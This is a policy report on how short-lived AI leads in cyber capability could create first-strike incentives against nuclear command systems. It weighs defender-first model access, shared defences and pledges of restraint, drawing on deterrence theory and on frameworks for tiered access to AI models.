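# Reducing the danger of short-lived AI advantages: early access for defenders, shared defences and restraint towards nuclear command

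## Background: short AI leads, vulnerable software and the fear of a first strike

A state or company that leads in artificial intelligence may, for some months, be able to break into computer systems in ways that its rivals can neither match nor defend against. This report calls such a period a *window*. Windows are worrying partly because a government that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to use it soon, and its rivals can work this out too. The worst case is a first strike, an opening attack meant to leave the other side unable to hit back. This becomes easier to imagine if the attacker can reach the systems that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack and order a response.

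Three measures might remove a short-lived AI advantage before anyone acts on it. AI developers can give defenders early access to the strongest models for finding software vulnerabilities. Leading states can share defensive tools with their rivals, and all states can pledge not to attack nuclear command systems. It matters whether each measure makes a first strike less attractive, since one that protects only one side could make a strike more attractive.

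### How steady progress opens a window

AI progress looks fairly smooth when researchers average it over many tasks, but success at cyberattacks can rise more abruptly because an attack mostly either works or fails. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. At 60% per step, the whole attack succeeds about 0.6% of the time. At 80% it succeeds about 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Real attacks do not come in ten equal steps, but a model that is only somewhat more reliable at each step can still be good at attacks that its predecessor almost always failed to complete.

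A rival whose models are L months behind crosses each threshold L months after the leader, so the window lasts L months unless the rival's defenders fix the vulnerabilities sooner. The lag in time therefore matters more than the size of the lead on a benchmark, and a lead that never grows can still open a new window each time the leader crosses another threshold. Catching up does not repair anyone's software, so if neither side has fixed its vulnerabilities by then, both can attack.

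Something like this happened in spring 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Two models then performed well above that trend. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was rerun with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained it for this; the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The other model was OpenAI's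 GPT-5.5. On 7 May OpenAI announced a limited preview of a security version, GPT-5.5-Cyber (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026), which The Decoder put roughly level with Mythos on attack benchmarks (*OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*). Anthropic's nearest competitor had thus caught up in about a month. Both companies are American and both restricted access, so the episode is weak evidence about how long one state's lead over another would last.

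### Flaws, exploits and patches

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a program misbehave, and an *exploit* is a working method of using one. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from it. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists. The model found one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that had been there for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. A state that collects zero-days as weapons can use each one only until somebody on the other side finds the same flaw and repairs it.

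The repair is a *patch*, a changed version of the software that removes the flaw, such as the updates Firefox downloads in the background. A patch protects a machine only once the machine is running it. The time between someone finding or disclosing a flaw and the fix running on the affected machines is the *patch gap*, and a lot of harm happens during it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft had issued the relevant patch. (An N-day is a flaw that is already public but that many machines still have.) A patch can also help attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old version with the new one and work back from what changed. This work was slow and few specialists could do it, which used to give defenders some weeks, but in tests models like Mythos Preview have cut that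 delay to hours.

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download, so its maker cannot restrict its use. For example, once a hacker has downloaded GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, Z.ai cannot take it back. GLM-5.3 is about as good at hacking as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

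### Nuclear command and the reasons for striking early

*Nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3) consists of the people, sensors and networks that leaders rely on to detect an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons, including early-warning satellites and radio links to submarines. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists command and control infrastructure as one part of the nuclear enterprise, along with weapons, delivery systems and platforms. Of these parts, it is the one most obviously made up of computers and networks, but governments keep secret how much of it an outsider could reach.

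A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the standard means, but they may be of little use if orders can't reach them, so an attack on NC3 could matter as much as an attack on the weapons. *Crisis stability* means that neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. It exists between two states whose missiles would survive a surprise attack, but not between two that keep all their missiles at known, unprotected sites, because whoever fires first disarms the other.

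Strategists distinguish two motives for attacking first. A state launches a *preventive attack* because it expects to be weaker later. Israel did this in 1981 when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, before Iraq had any nuclear weapon. A state launches a *pre-emptive attack* because it believes the other side is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967, although historians disagree about how close Egypt was to attacking.

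A short-lived AI lead can give both the leader and the state that is behind a motive to attack. The leader may want to strike before its advantage runs out, and the other state may fear this and strike first. The state that is behind may also fear that the leader is gradually gaining a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. It might then sabotage the leader's data centres while it still can. Neither motive is enough by itself to start a war, since a government also has to think that the attack would work and that waiting would be worse.

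Political scientists describe the problem more generally, using an idea that goes back to Robert Jervis in 1978. Each side has less reason to attack if a technology helps defenders more than attackers, and more reason if it helps attackers more. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) took nine arguments that hackers have the upper hand and nine that defenders do, asked how AI would change each, and concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer about which side AI helps. Lohn also went through 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jervis and two co-authors had collected, including that superiority in this domain is fleeting and that cyber capabilities are likely to be first-strike weapons. If both are right, a side with a lead may have reason to strike before it loses that lead.

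### Where the remedies come from

Most of the proposed remedies derive from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up helpful ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that bans on commercially attractive technologies will probably be evaded, but that people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. With nanotechnology, for instance, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers gained the offensive capability. The idea adds a goal that is easier to reach than prohibition, because a delay can be useful even if it is temporary.

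Bostrom considered an advance that helps offence and defence equally to be neutral, unless a responsible country made it. In that case, he welcomed the country's added superiority over potential enemies. This may be reasonable from the leading country's point of view, but its potential enemies will see the same superiority as a reason to worry about a first strike.

Twenty years later, Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle that research funders and regulators could apply. They distinguish defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes, with low-emission energy as the precedent. They conclude that it is sometimes possible to foresee the risks and to shift the relative timing of technologies. They add that the principle can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, which is encouraging for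 anyone starting after dangerous models exist.

Models that find vulnerabilities fit this scheme badly, though. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the improvements that make a model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. This leaves no separate defensive technology to speed up, but policy can still influence who has the model and when. *Differential access* means deciding who may use which AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The simplest form is *defender-first access*, in which a developer releases a model with strong hacking ability to vetted defenders before anyone else.

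That raises the question of who does the vetting. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which means building technologies that favour defence without giving a small group extreme and opaque power. His model is Switzerland, where mountains that are hard to invade have helped a decentralised government survive. Buterin's d/acc adds a distrust of gatekeepers and a preference for tools that stay safe whoever holds them. Defender-first access does poorly on gatekeeping, since one company picks the defenders. Whether a tool stays safe whoever holds it is a good test for anything a state might give a rival.

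Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), answers the objection he found most compelling, that there is no time to build these defences if human-level AI is three years away. He would start with legal liability. If that proved too weak, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. He also expects governments to exempt their own militaries from safety rules by default, which is a serious gap when the feared attacker is a state.

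In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that building the best model gets more expensive every year, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly. An ability that first required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. Keeping a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands indefinitely would therefore require increasingly intrusive policies that worked less and less well. Toner suggests treating the delay between an ability appearing in the best models and becoming widely available as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited time in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cybersecurity, that could mean helping infrastructure operators rework their practices, building the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and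 planning for recovery after a large attack.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, since someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators might prove very hard to reform. She writes about terrorists and other malicious users and sets aside the race between great powers. Applying her idea to states takes an extra step, but defenders could be making repairs during the same months in which a leader could attack, provided they have the leader's model. The defenders' *head start* is the time they have with a model before attackers obtain one of similar ability.

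### The three measures

Defender-first access limits what an attack can achieve. If the people who maintain operating systems, banks and power grids fix their flaws during the head start, later attackers will have fewer to exploit, and so will the leader's own government. The best-known case is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which gave Mythos Preview to launch partners such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase and to over 40 other organisations. The named launch partners are all headquartered in the United States. Much of their software also runs in other countries, but fixing it may not protect a rival state's own systems.

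Sharing defences with a rival changes who holds the capability. A leader that shares patches, reports of flaws or a restricted scanning tool deliberately shortens its own lead. But the rival could also use a scanning tool to find flaws to attack. There is a modest precedent for at least discussing cooperation. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* members of both delegations ask whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse by third parties. That is probably easier to discuss than sharing defences, because neither government has to help protect the other from its own hackers.

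A pledge not to attack NC3 works by changing what each side expects the other to do, not by repairing software or transferring capability. A government that trusts its warning sensors and its launch orders to keep working has less reason to fire early in a crisis. But a state planning such an attack would also make the pledge, so the pledge seems to need a *costly signal* behind it, an act that a state with other intentions would not find worthwhile. Giving up a hacking unit that had trained for attacks on nuclear command would be such a signal, if the other side could verify it.

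## How a temporary advantage creates an incentive to strike first

All three measures aim to change a government's calculation about whether to attack. That calculation, written out below with illustrative numbers, differs for a state with an advantage, a state that is falling behind, and either of them in a crisis. Nobody can put a nuclear war and a trade agreement on one scale, and leaders don't reason with formulas, but the arithmetic makes it easier to see which quantities matter and whether a policy raises or lowers them.

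### The leader's temptation

Suppose the leader has a chance p of disabling its rival's ability to retaliate. If the strike works, the leader gains G. If it fails, the leader suffers a loss R from retaliation. Either way it pays a fixed cost C, such as broken alliances and lost trade. If holding back counts as zero, striking is worth pG − (1 − p)R − C, which is positive only when

p > (R + C) / (G + R).

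With G = 10, R = 100 and C = 5, the threshold is 105/110, or about 0.955, so a leader that was 90% sure of success would still hold back. The threshold is high because the loss from retaliation would be much larger than the gain from victory. If C is larger than G, even certain success would not be enough.

The threshold falls if the leader also expects to lose something by waiting. A leader that expects to lose 20 once its window closes needs only p > 85/110, about 0.77. This expected loss is the main reason to worry about short leads in particular. The threshold also falls if retaliation would hurt less. With R = 20 and no loss from waiting, for instance, it is 0.83.

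Strategists disagree about whether that last case is realistic. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described the dispute in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Most academics think a strike that destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be nearly useless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. The US government has long preferred *damage limitation*, because it considers losing two cities very different from losing twenty. Someone who accepts damage limitation should use a smaller R, and will therefore worry more about partial improvements in the leader's ability to strike.

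p is also easy to overestimate, because a disarming strike requires several tasks to all succeed. If the attacker must disable submarines, mobile launchers, silos and command networks, and has an independent 98% chance of success with each, its overall chance is only 92%. It would need a chance of nearly 99% on each task for p to reach 0.955.

### The preventive motive of the state that is behind

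Suppose the state that is behind, the laggard, values war now at 30, an undisturbed future at 100, and a future in which the leader has overpowered it at 0. If q is the chance that the leader will overpower it, waiting is worth 100(1 − q). War is the better option for the laggard when q exceeds 70%, because waiting is then worth less than 30.

Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". The laggard fears weaker bargaining power, growing demands from its rival, and a later war on worse terms. The 70% figure depends heavily on how bad an immediate war would be, and the laggard may have milder options. Covert sabotage of the leader's data centres, for example, might work without starting a war. If the laggard therefore values sabotage at 60, it would choose it once q passed 40%.

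In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when both could do better by making a deal. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is always some division of the disputed goods that both would prefer to fighting. One of his answers is that states cannot always commit themselves to keep a deal. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but no court or police force will hold it to the promise once it is strong enough to demand more. Its rival can foresee this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. This can happen even if neither side is greedy, misinformed or irrational.

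Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Let D be the coming rise in one state's chance of winning a war, and d the share of the disputed goods that fighting would destroy. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, bargaining breaks down when

D(1 − d) > d.

If fighting destroys a fifth of the goods, the chance of winning has to shift by more than 25 percentage points to give the declining side a reason to strike first. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. This is roughly why nuclear weapons discourage preventive war. It also suggests that sabotage is the more plausible danger, because if an attack destroys only 5% of what is at stake, a shift of just over five points is enough. But Powell assumes that the fight settles the matter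 permanently, whereas sabotage may only delay the leader by some months, so the formula overstates the appeal of sabotage.

The same logic applies to a leader that expects to lose its advantage soon. It would want lasting concessions, which the laggard could promise but would have little reason to honour after catching up. Under Powell's condition, the leader therefore has a motive to strike first when its lead is about to shrink, and the laggard has one when the lead is about to grow. Both motives come from large, rapid shifts in power. When an imbalance is steady, even if it is big, both sides can settle on terms that reflect it.

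### Fear of the other side's attack

The third calculation matters most in a crisis, when neither side wants war but each suspects the other of preparing to strike. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, compared this situation to that of a householder who comes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

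Suppose that striking first costs a side 40, whatever the other does, and that suffering the first blow costs 100. If s is the chance that the other side will strike, waiting costs 100s on average. Striking first is the better choice once 100s exceeds 40, so the threshold is s = 0.4. Now suppose that both sides harden their systems, for instance by fixing software and adding backup radio links, so that suffering the first blow costs 60. The threshold rises to 40/60, or 0.67, and each side can live with a good deal more suspicion before it attacks. (Hardening only one side can have a different effect, because it also changes what the other side expects.)

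This is a simple case of a rule in Schelling's book. He compares what a side loses by attacking when the other would not have attacked with what it loses by holding back when the other attacks. A side should hold back as long as the odds of the other attacking are lower than the ratio of the first loss to the second. In the example, that ratio is 40 to 60 before hardening and 40 to 20 afterwards.

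Schelling found that, between calculating opponents, knowing that the other side is afraid mostly does not make either side more dangerous. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attacks 0. He then gave each side some chance, known to both, of attacking for no good reason. At 20% each, both still choose peace. If either chance passes 50%, both attack at once. Below that threshold, fear of the other side's fear does not add to the danger. Fearon notes that Powell also later argued that rational adversaries would not go to war because of this kind of mutual fear.

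Schelling found that the spiral can still arise through the warning system. Any such system can miss a real attack or mistake a flock of birds for one. A government that grows more afraid will act on weaker evidence, which makes it less likely to miss an attack but more likely to launch one by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and also acts on weaker evidence, which gives the first government more to fear in turn. Both sides can behave sensibly at every step and still end up in more danger.

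This part of Schelling's work is probably the most relevant to AI. A state that suspects hackers have entered its early-warning network doesn't know whether to trust the network when it shows no attack. It may respond by launching on less evidence, even if the intruders only meant to spy or there were no intruders. Schelling compared rival states to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they can't do business. By the same reasoning, a state may gain from paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or from visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack. But Schelling warned that some technical improvements make matters worse, because they tempt both sides to accept more false alarms.

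Fearon reached a similar result by asking which peaceful deals would survive. Suppose fighting a war loses each side the equivalent of a tenth of the value of the disputed goods. If the side that attacks first has a 55% chance of winning, each side needs more than 45% of the goods to refrain from attacking, and many divisions give both sides that much. If striking first raises the chance to 65%, each side needs more than 55%, which no division can give to both. Powell shows that this condition is equivalent to his own, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the advantage of striking first.

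Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every deal. He pointed out that even in July 1914 European leaders did not think the advantage was that large, and that they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other disputes more dangerous. I expect the same with AI, except that a new hacking capability can appear within weeks, while European armies in 1914 had had years to get used to their weapons.

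### What states have done with their windows

Political scientists call the leader's situation a window of opportunity and the laggard's a window of vulnerability. Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of opportunity* (1984) asks whether states take advantage of such windows. The historical record on this question is mixed.

Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Japan's leaders decided to attack Russia in 1904 even though their chief of staff put the odds of winning at about fifty-fifty, and only if the attack began immediately. The Russians were confident that Japan would not dare. Japan could not correct them, because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A state with a stock of zero-days likewise cannot reveal how it would win without making winning harder.

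Lebow's later work, *The Past and Future of War*, seriously challenges the three calculations above. Using a new data set of wars since 1648, he finds that rising, great and dominant powers seldom fought mainly for security or material gain, and much more often for standing. He sees no support in the data for theories that trace war to shifts in power, or for rationalist theories such as Fearon's. However, motives are hard to classify, and leaders who fear decline may well talk about honour. A list of wars also omits cases in which a state had a temporary advantage but did not attack.

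The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the several years when it had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not, even though it faced no risk of nuclear retaliation. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy explained that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate such a strike, and that they wanted neither another war nor the role of aggressor. In terms of the first calculation, C was larger than G.

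Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes a second case in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* According to Pimpale, a secret US government study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The US Navy was also tracking Soviet submarines unusually well in those years. Winter-Levy agrees about the tracking but says it was never good enough for a disarming strike, and the United States did not attempt one.

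States that are losing ground also have other ways to respond. Military Strategy Magazine notes that in most cases they have bought more weapons and conscripted more soldiers. In the second calculation, these responses lower q, which makes waiting more attractive.

The nuclear cases deserve more weight here than the older ones. Japan could gamble on even odds in 1904 because defeat would not have destroyed its cities. But leaders act on their own estimate of the chance of success, which can be badly wrong. Van Evera (1984), in *Cult of the Offensive*, describes how Europeans before 1914 ignored the American Civil War, the Boer War and other conflicts in which new weapons had favoured the defender. Every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine anyway. A government that believed a domestic AI company's sales claims could similarly overestimate its chance of success.

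### Can AI make a disarming strike reliable enough?

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think that nuclear deterrence will probably survive advanced AI. They made the case in *Foreign Affairs* and, at greater length, to 80,000 Hours. They argue that to escape retaliation, an attacker has to find and destroy all the rival's weapons, block the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the rival launches.

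Submarines are the hardest targets because an attacker must search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could ruin the attack.

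Mobile launchers are more exposed. Armed forces already collect more satellite images than analysts can examine, and AI is good at examining them. But many of the countermeasures are cheap. A state can hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster, and it doesn't need AI as good as the leader's to do any of these.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. NC3 is large and varied. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in the American network, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. An attacker would have to break into networks that are probably among the best protected anywhere, then stay inside them undetected for a long time. It also couldn't rehearse the attack, since a test on the real network might look like the start of the war, and a simulation would be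 only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system.

Even a completely successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter of instructions from the prime minister, to be opened if the country has been destroyed. Russia has a Soviet-era system, Perimeter, meant to ensure retaliation if the leadership is dead. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack would be more useful for buying time to hunt submarines and launchers with other weapons. On this account, hacking raises p only as part of a much larger military operation.

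The best argument against striking first may be that no one can test whether the strike would work. A president who heard that an AI system had located every Chinese warhead would have to risk the country on a claim no one had checked. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible but not certain enough to justify trying it.

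The opposing case appeared in June 2026. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that deterrence has survived because a disarming strike was too expensive, and that AI could make it cheap. He lists six things an attacker must do:

- prevent the other side from launching as soon as it detects an attack
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
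- destroy its silos
- intercept any missiles that survive
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons

The argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is the cost of countering one more enemy weapon relative to the cost of building that weapon. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the ratio heavily favours the attacker. But much of the price of aerospace hardware pays for the work of engineers, lawyers and managers. If AI did most of that work, the interceptor might cost $100,000, while a rival without the same AI would still pay $1 million for each missile.

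The leader could then afford fleets of radar satellites to spot submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might reduce the death toll of a strike from millions to tens of thousands, and so weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He doubts that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, but thinks attackers could use flaws found by AI to confuse or delay them.

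Pimpale says that none of this exists yet. In his longer paper, he notes that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If one interceptor were fired at each missile, they would stop about 24 missiles on average. He expects good enough AI in the mid-2030s, and estimates that a country would then need to keep a sufficient lead for two to five years to build the rest.

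The two sides disagree mainly about who would win the race between measures and countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect states to protect their arsenals because so much depends on it, and think the attacker has the harder job. Pimpale replies that a leader with better AI would counter each new defence faster than the state that is behind could invent the next. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects AI to help those who hide as well as those who search, since it could generate false images, feed misleading data to the other side's sensors and run drones that imitate submarines.

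The timing supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani, at least for the short leads at issue here. Pimpale's argument needs the leader's costs to fall while the laggard's stay high. But he puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and a laggard that far behind would get much the same savings long before the leader had finished a project that takes two to five years. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* points out that armed forces also need years to absorb AI, which makes a lead of a few months nearly meaningless on the battlefield. However, Pimpale expects leads to grow once AI speeds up its own development and governments guard its secrets more closely, which would make his case much stronger.

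Two capabilities, hacking and the analysis of intelligence that a state has already collected, could still change within months. Winter-Levy singles out the second because a rival might not notice the improvement. Unlike better software, a fleet of new satellites is visible to everyone and gives the other side time to respond. So a short lead probably can't raise p to anything like 0.955 by itself, but it can leave the laggard unsure how high p has gone.

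It is unclear whether that uncertainty is good or bad. The Modern War Institute suggests that it may discourage a first strike, because no attacker could trust its information about the other side's forces, but that it may also drive an arms race and more aggressive spying. Horowitz (2026) argues that predictions of AI-driven escalation rest on pessimistic assumptions about how governments handle uncertainty, and that the risks might instead make governments more careful about using algorithms for early warning. Winter-Levy is fairly confident in deterrence but worries that states might defend it by giving lower-ranking officers the authority to launch or by cutting back on radio contact with their forces. Either step makes retaliation more certain but accidents more likely, and raises s in the third calculation.

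### How likely is a preventive attack?

The laggard may decide to act before the leader has any of these capabilities. Pimpale says it could expand its arsenal, sabotage the leader's AI or negotiate a treaty, but warns that sabotage only works before the leader has trained the models that matter. He thinks a treaty would be difficult because the leader gains little from one that helps only the other side. He also expects the mere belief that an AI advantage is coming to shorten decision times and increase reliance on launching at the first warning.

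Estimates of the risk of preventive war vary widely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Burdette and co-authors, who consider such a war unlikely, at the low extreme and Dan Hendrycks and co-authors at the high extreme. An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state builds a superintelligence. Its author sides with the pessimists and sees a significant risk of war, mostly because no deal about the future would be enforceable.

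Patell and Guest accept that a government which feared for its country's survival might think the risk of nuclear war worth taking. But they say it would have to believe that AI can deliver a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Because the probabilities of these steps multiply, a laggard that gave each one an even chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put q at 12.5%. To reach the illustrative threshold of 70%, it would need to be almost 90% sure of each step.

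The laggard also doesn't have to be sure that the leader is harmless. Its fear only has to stay below the threshold for striking, so even partly convincing reassurance, such as the costly signals mentioned earlier, may be enough. Winter-Levy adds that political leaders know what nuclear war looks like but can only guess at life under a rival that has won the AI race. He thinks this makes them give more weight to the risk of retaliation. A government that regards any loss of independence as the end of the regime could instead give more weight to the danger of a rival's victory.

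On balance, the low estimates seem more convincing for open war between nuclear powers. The lagging state would have to be very confident about a technology its own experts still disagree about, and it can hide launchers or build more missiles in the meantime. However, a state might choose sabotage at a much lower level of fear, and then find that the leading state treats it as an act of war.

A short lead pushes the leader to act quickly, but it may make the laggard less likely to strike first. Patell and Guest point out that a laggard that expects to catch up has less reason to attack, because it only needs to get through a limited period of being behind.

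## How early access for defenders works

Defender-first access needs a rule for who counts as a defender and how much access each one gets. The most detailed rule so far is a framework by Shaun Ee, Jam Kraprayoon and colleagues, who coined the term "differential access" in May 2025, eleven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon explain that the aim of differential access is to increase defenders' advantage over attackers, so a developer should push useful tools towards defenders as well as keep dangerous ones from attackers.

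### Matching the model to the defender

The framework gives a developer three approaches, which get stricter as a model gets more dangerous. A developer that *promotes access* spreads a capability as widely as it can, perhaps by publishing the model's parameters or by subsidising defenders who couldn't otherwise afford it. This suits capabilities that add little to what attackers already have.

A developer that *manages access* sorts users into tiers. Large software makers might get a model with almost no restrictions. Smaller security firms might get a version that will write an exploit to demonstrate a flaw but won't plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary model with its safeguards on.

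A developer that *denies by default* admits only a handful of organisations. Under the framework, this approach is for capabilities that would give a criminal group the powers of a state, or that find and exploit flaws too fast for the usual practice of reporting them privately and waiting for a fix. The developer should still look for ways to help other defenders. It could keep the model to itself but run simulated attacks on their behalf and tell them what it found.

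The choice depends partly on how dangerous the model is. Real-world danger is hard to measure, so the framework uses the model's skill instead, rated on a scale from AISI. The scale runs from 0 (no ability) through 2 (someone with one to three years in cybersecurity) and 4 (a seasoned expert) to 6 (a well-resourced state). A developer tests several skills and uses the highest score.

The choice also depends on the defender's *criticality*, which is how much other people rely on it, and its *maturity*, which is how well it protects its own systems and how quickly it could put a new tool to use. Defenders must be more mature to get more skilled models.

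Suppose a new model scores 5 at writing exploits and 2 at checking whether a network has the right settings. The developer treats the model as a 5, the level of a moderately resourced state. A browser maker applies for access. It has hundreds of millions of users, a large security team and its own source code, so it scores high on both counts and gets the model with few restrictions. The company can scan its code, confirm each flaw by exploiting it on a test machine, and send every user a fix.

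A water utility serving a town of 20,000 also applies for early access. The town can't do without the utility, but the utility has only one IT employee, and its pumps run on decades-old controllers. It doesn't have the controllers' source code, so if the model found a flaw in one, the utility could do little except report it to the manufacturer. Anyone who stole the employee's password would have a level 5 attack tool. The developer should therefore give the model to the controller's manufacturer and to the security firm that monitors the plant, and the utility should get the finished product from them.

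The utility may not need such a powerful model. According to the framework's analysis of five well-known attacks on infrastructure, bad settings mattered more than software flaws in every one. The hackers who shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 got in through a remote-access account with no second login step. A model with a top score of 2 might catch mistakes like that, and a developer could safely give it to the utility directly.

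The two applicants' access also affects the incentives for a first strike differently. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, the update reaches users in Moscow and Beijing too, so every government loses a way to attack. An American utility that tightens its remote logins makes only the United States safer, which is worth doing but doesn't make an American attack on another country less likely to succeed.

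Independent security researchers are skilled and examine open-source code that nobody pays to check, but there are thousands of them, and a developer can't easily supervise them all. Under the framework, they get access after the critical organisations and are among the first to lose it if a model suddenly becomes more dangerous.

Strict tiers have their own drawback, which the framework calls an *offensive overhang*. If few defenders have used a capability, most will first encounter it when someone uses it against them. In its most extreme form, denial by default bars everyone except the developer and governments. This looks like the worst arrangement for preventing a first strike, because governments are the users most able to launch one.

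To run any tiered system, a developer has to check who its users are, control what the model will do for each of them, and monitor how they use it. Monitoring causes the most friction. The logs a developer would need to catch a hacker posing as a bank would also contain evidence of a real bank's weaknesses, so honest customers prefer to share less. Because developers compete for those customers, they are tempted to monitor less than their rivals do.

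### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began close to denying access by default, with about 50 organisations using Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 2 June it announced about 150 more, from over 15 countries, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The second group included many more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which had few members in the first.

Anthropic chooses partners by how much harm an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The utility in the example above would fall short of that figure by a factor of 5,000, but a company whose software runs thousands of utilities might qualify. New partners must also meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get the model, because anyone who stole a partner's login would have the same access to it.

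Partners use Mythos Preview mainly to scan their own code. Many also use it to write patches and to check new software before releasing it. Anthropic also suggests using it to simulate attacks, automate the detection of intruders and rewrite old programs in safer programming languages. Anthropic says it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed, because partners were finding flaws faster than anyone could check and repair them.

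In June Anthropic said it wanted to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, but had not yet built safeguards that were strong and precise enough, and knew of no other developer that had. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 members are at most one in a thousand of those. To reach some of the others, Anthropic planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program, which would approve organisations for specific defensive tasks. It had also released Claude Security, a product that scans code with its public models.

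The following week Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards and limited another, Mythos 5, to Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Ordinary users thus got a newer model sooner than the June announcement might suggest, but only the partners got the less restricted one.

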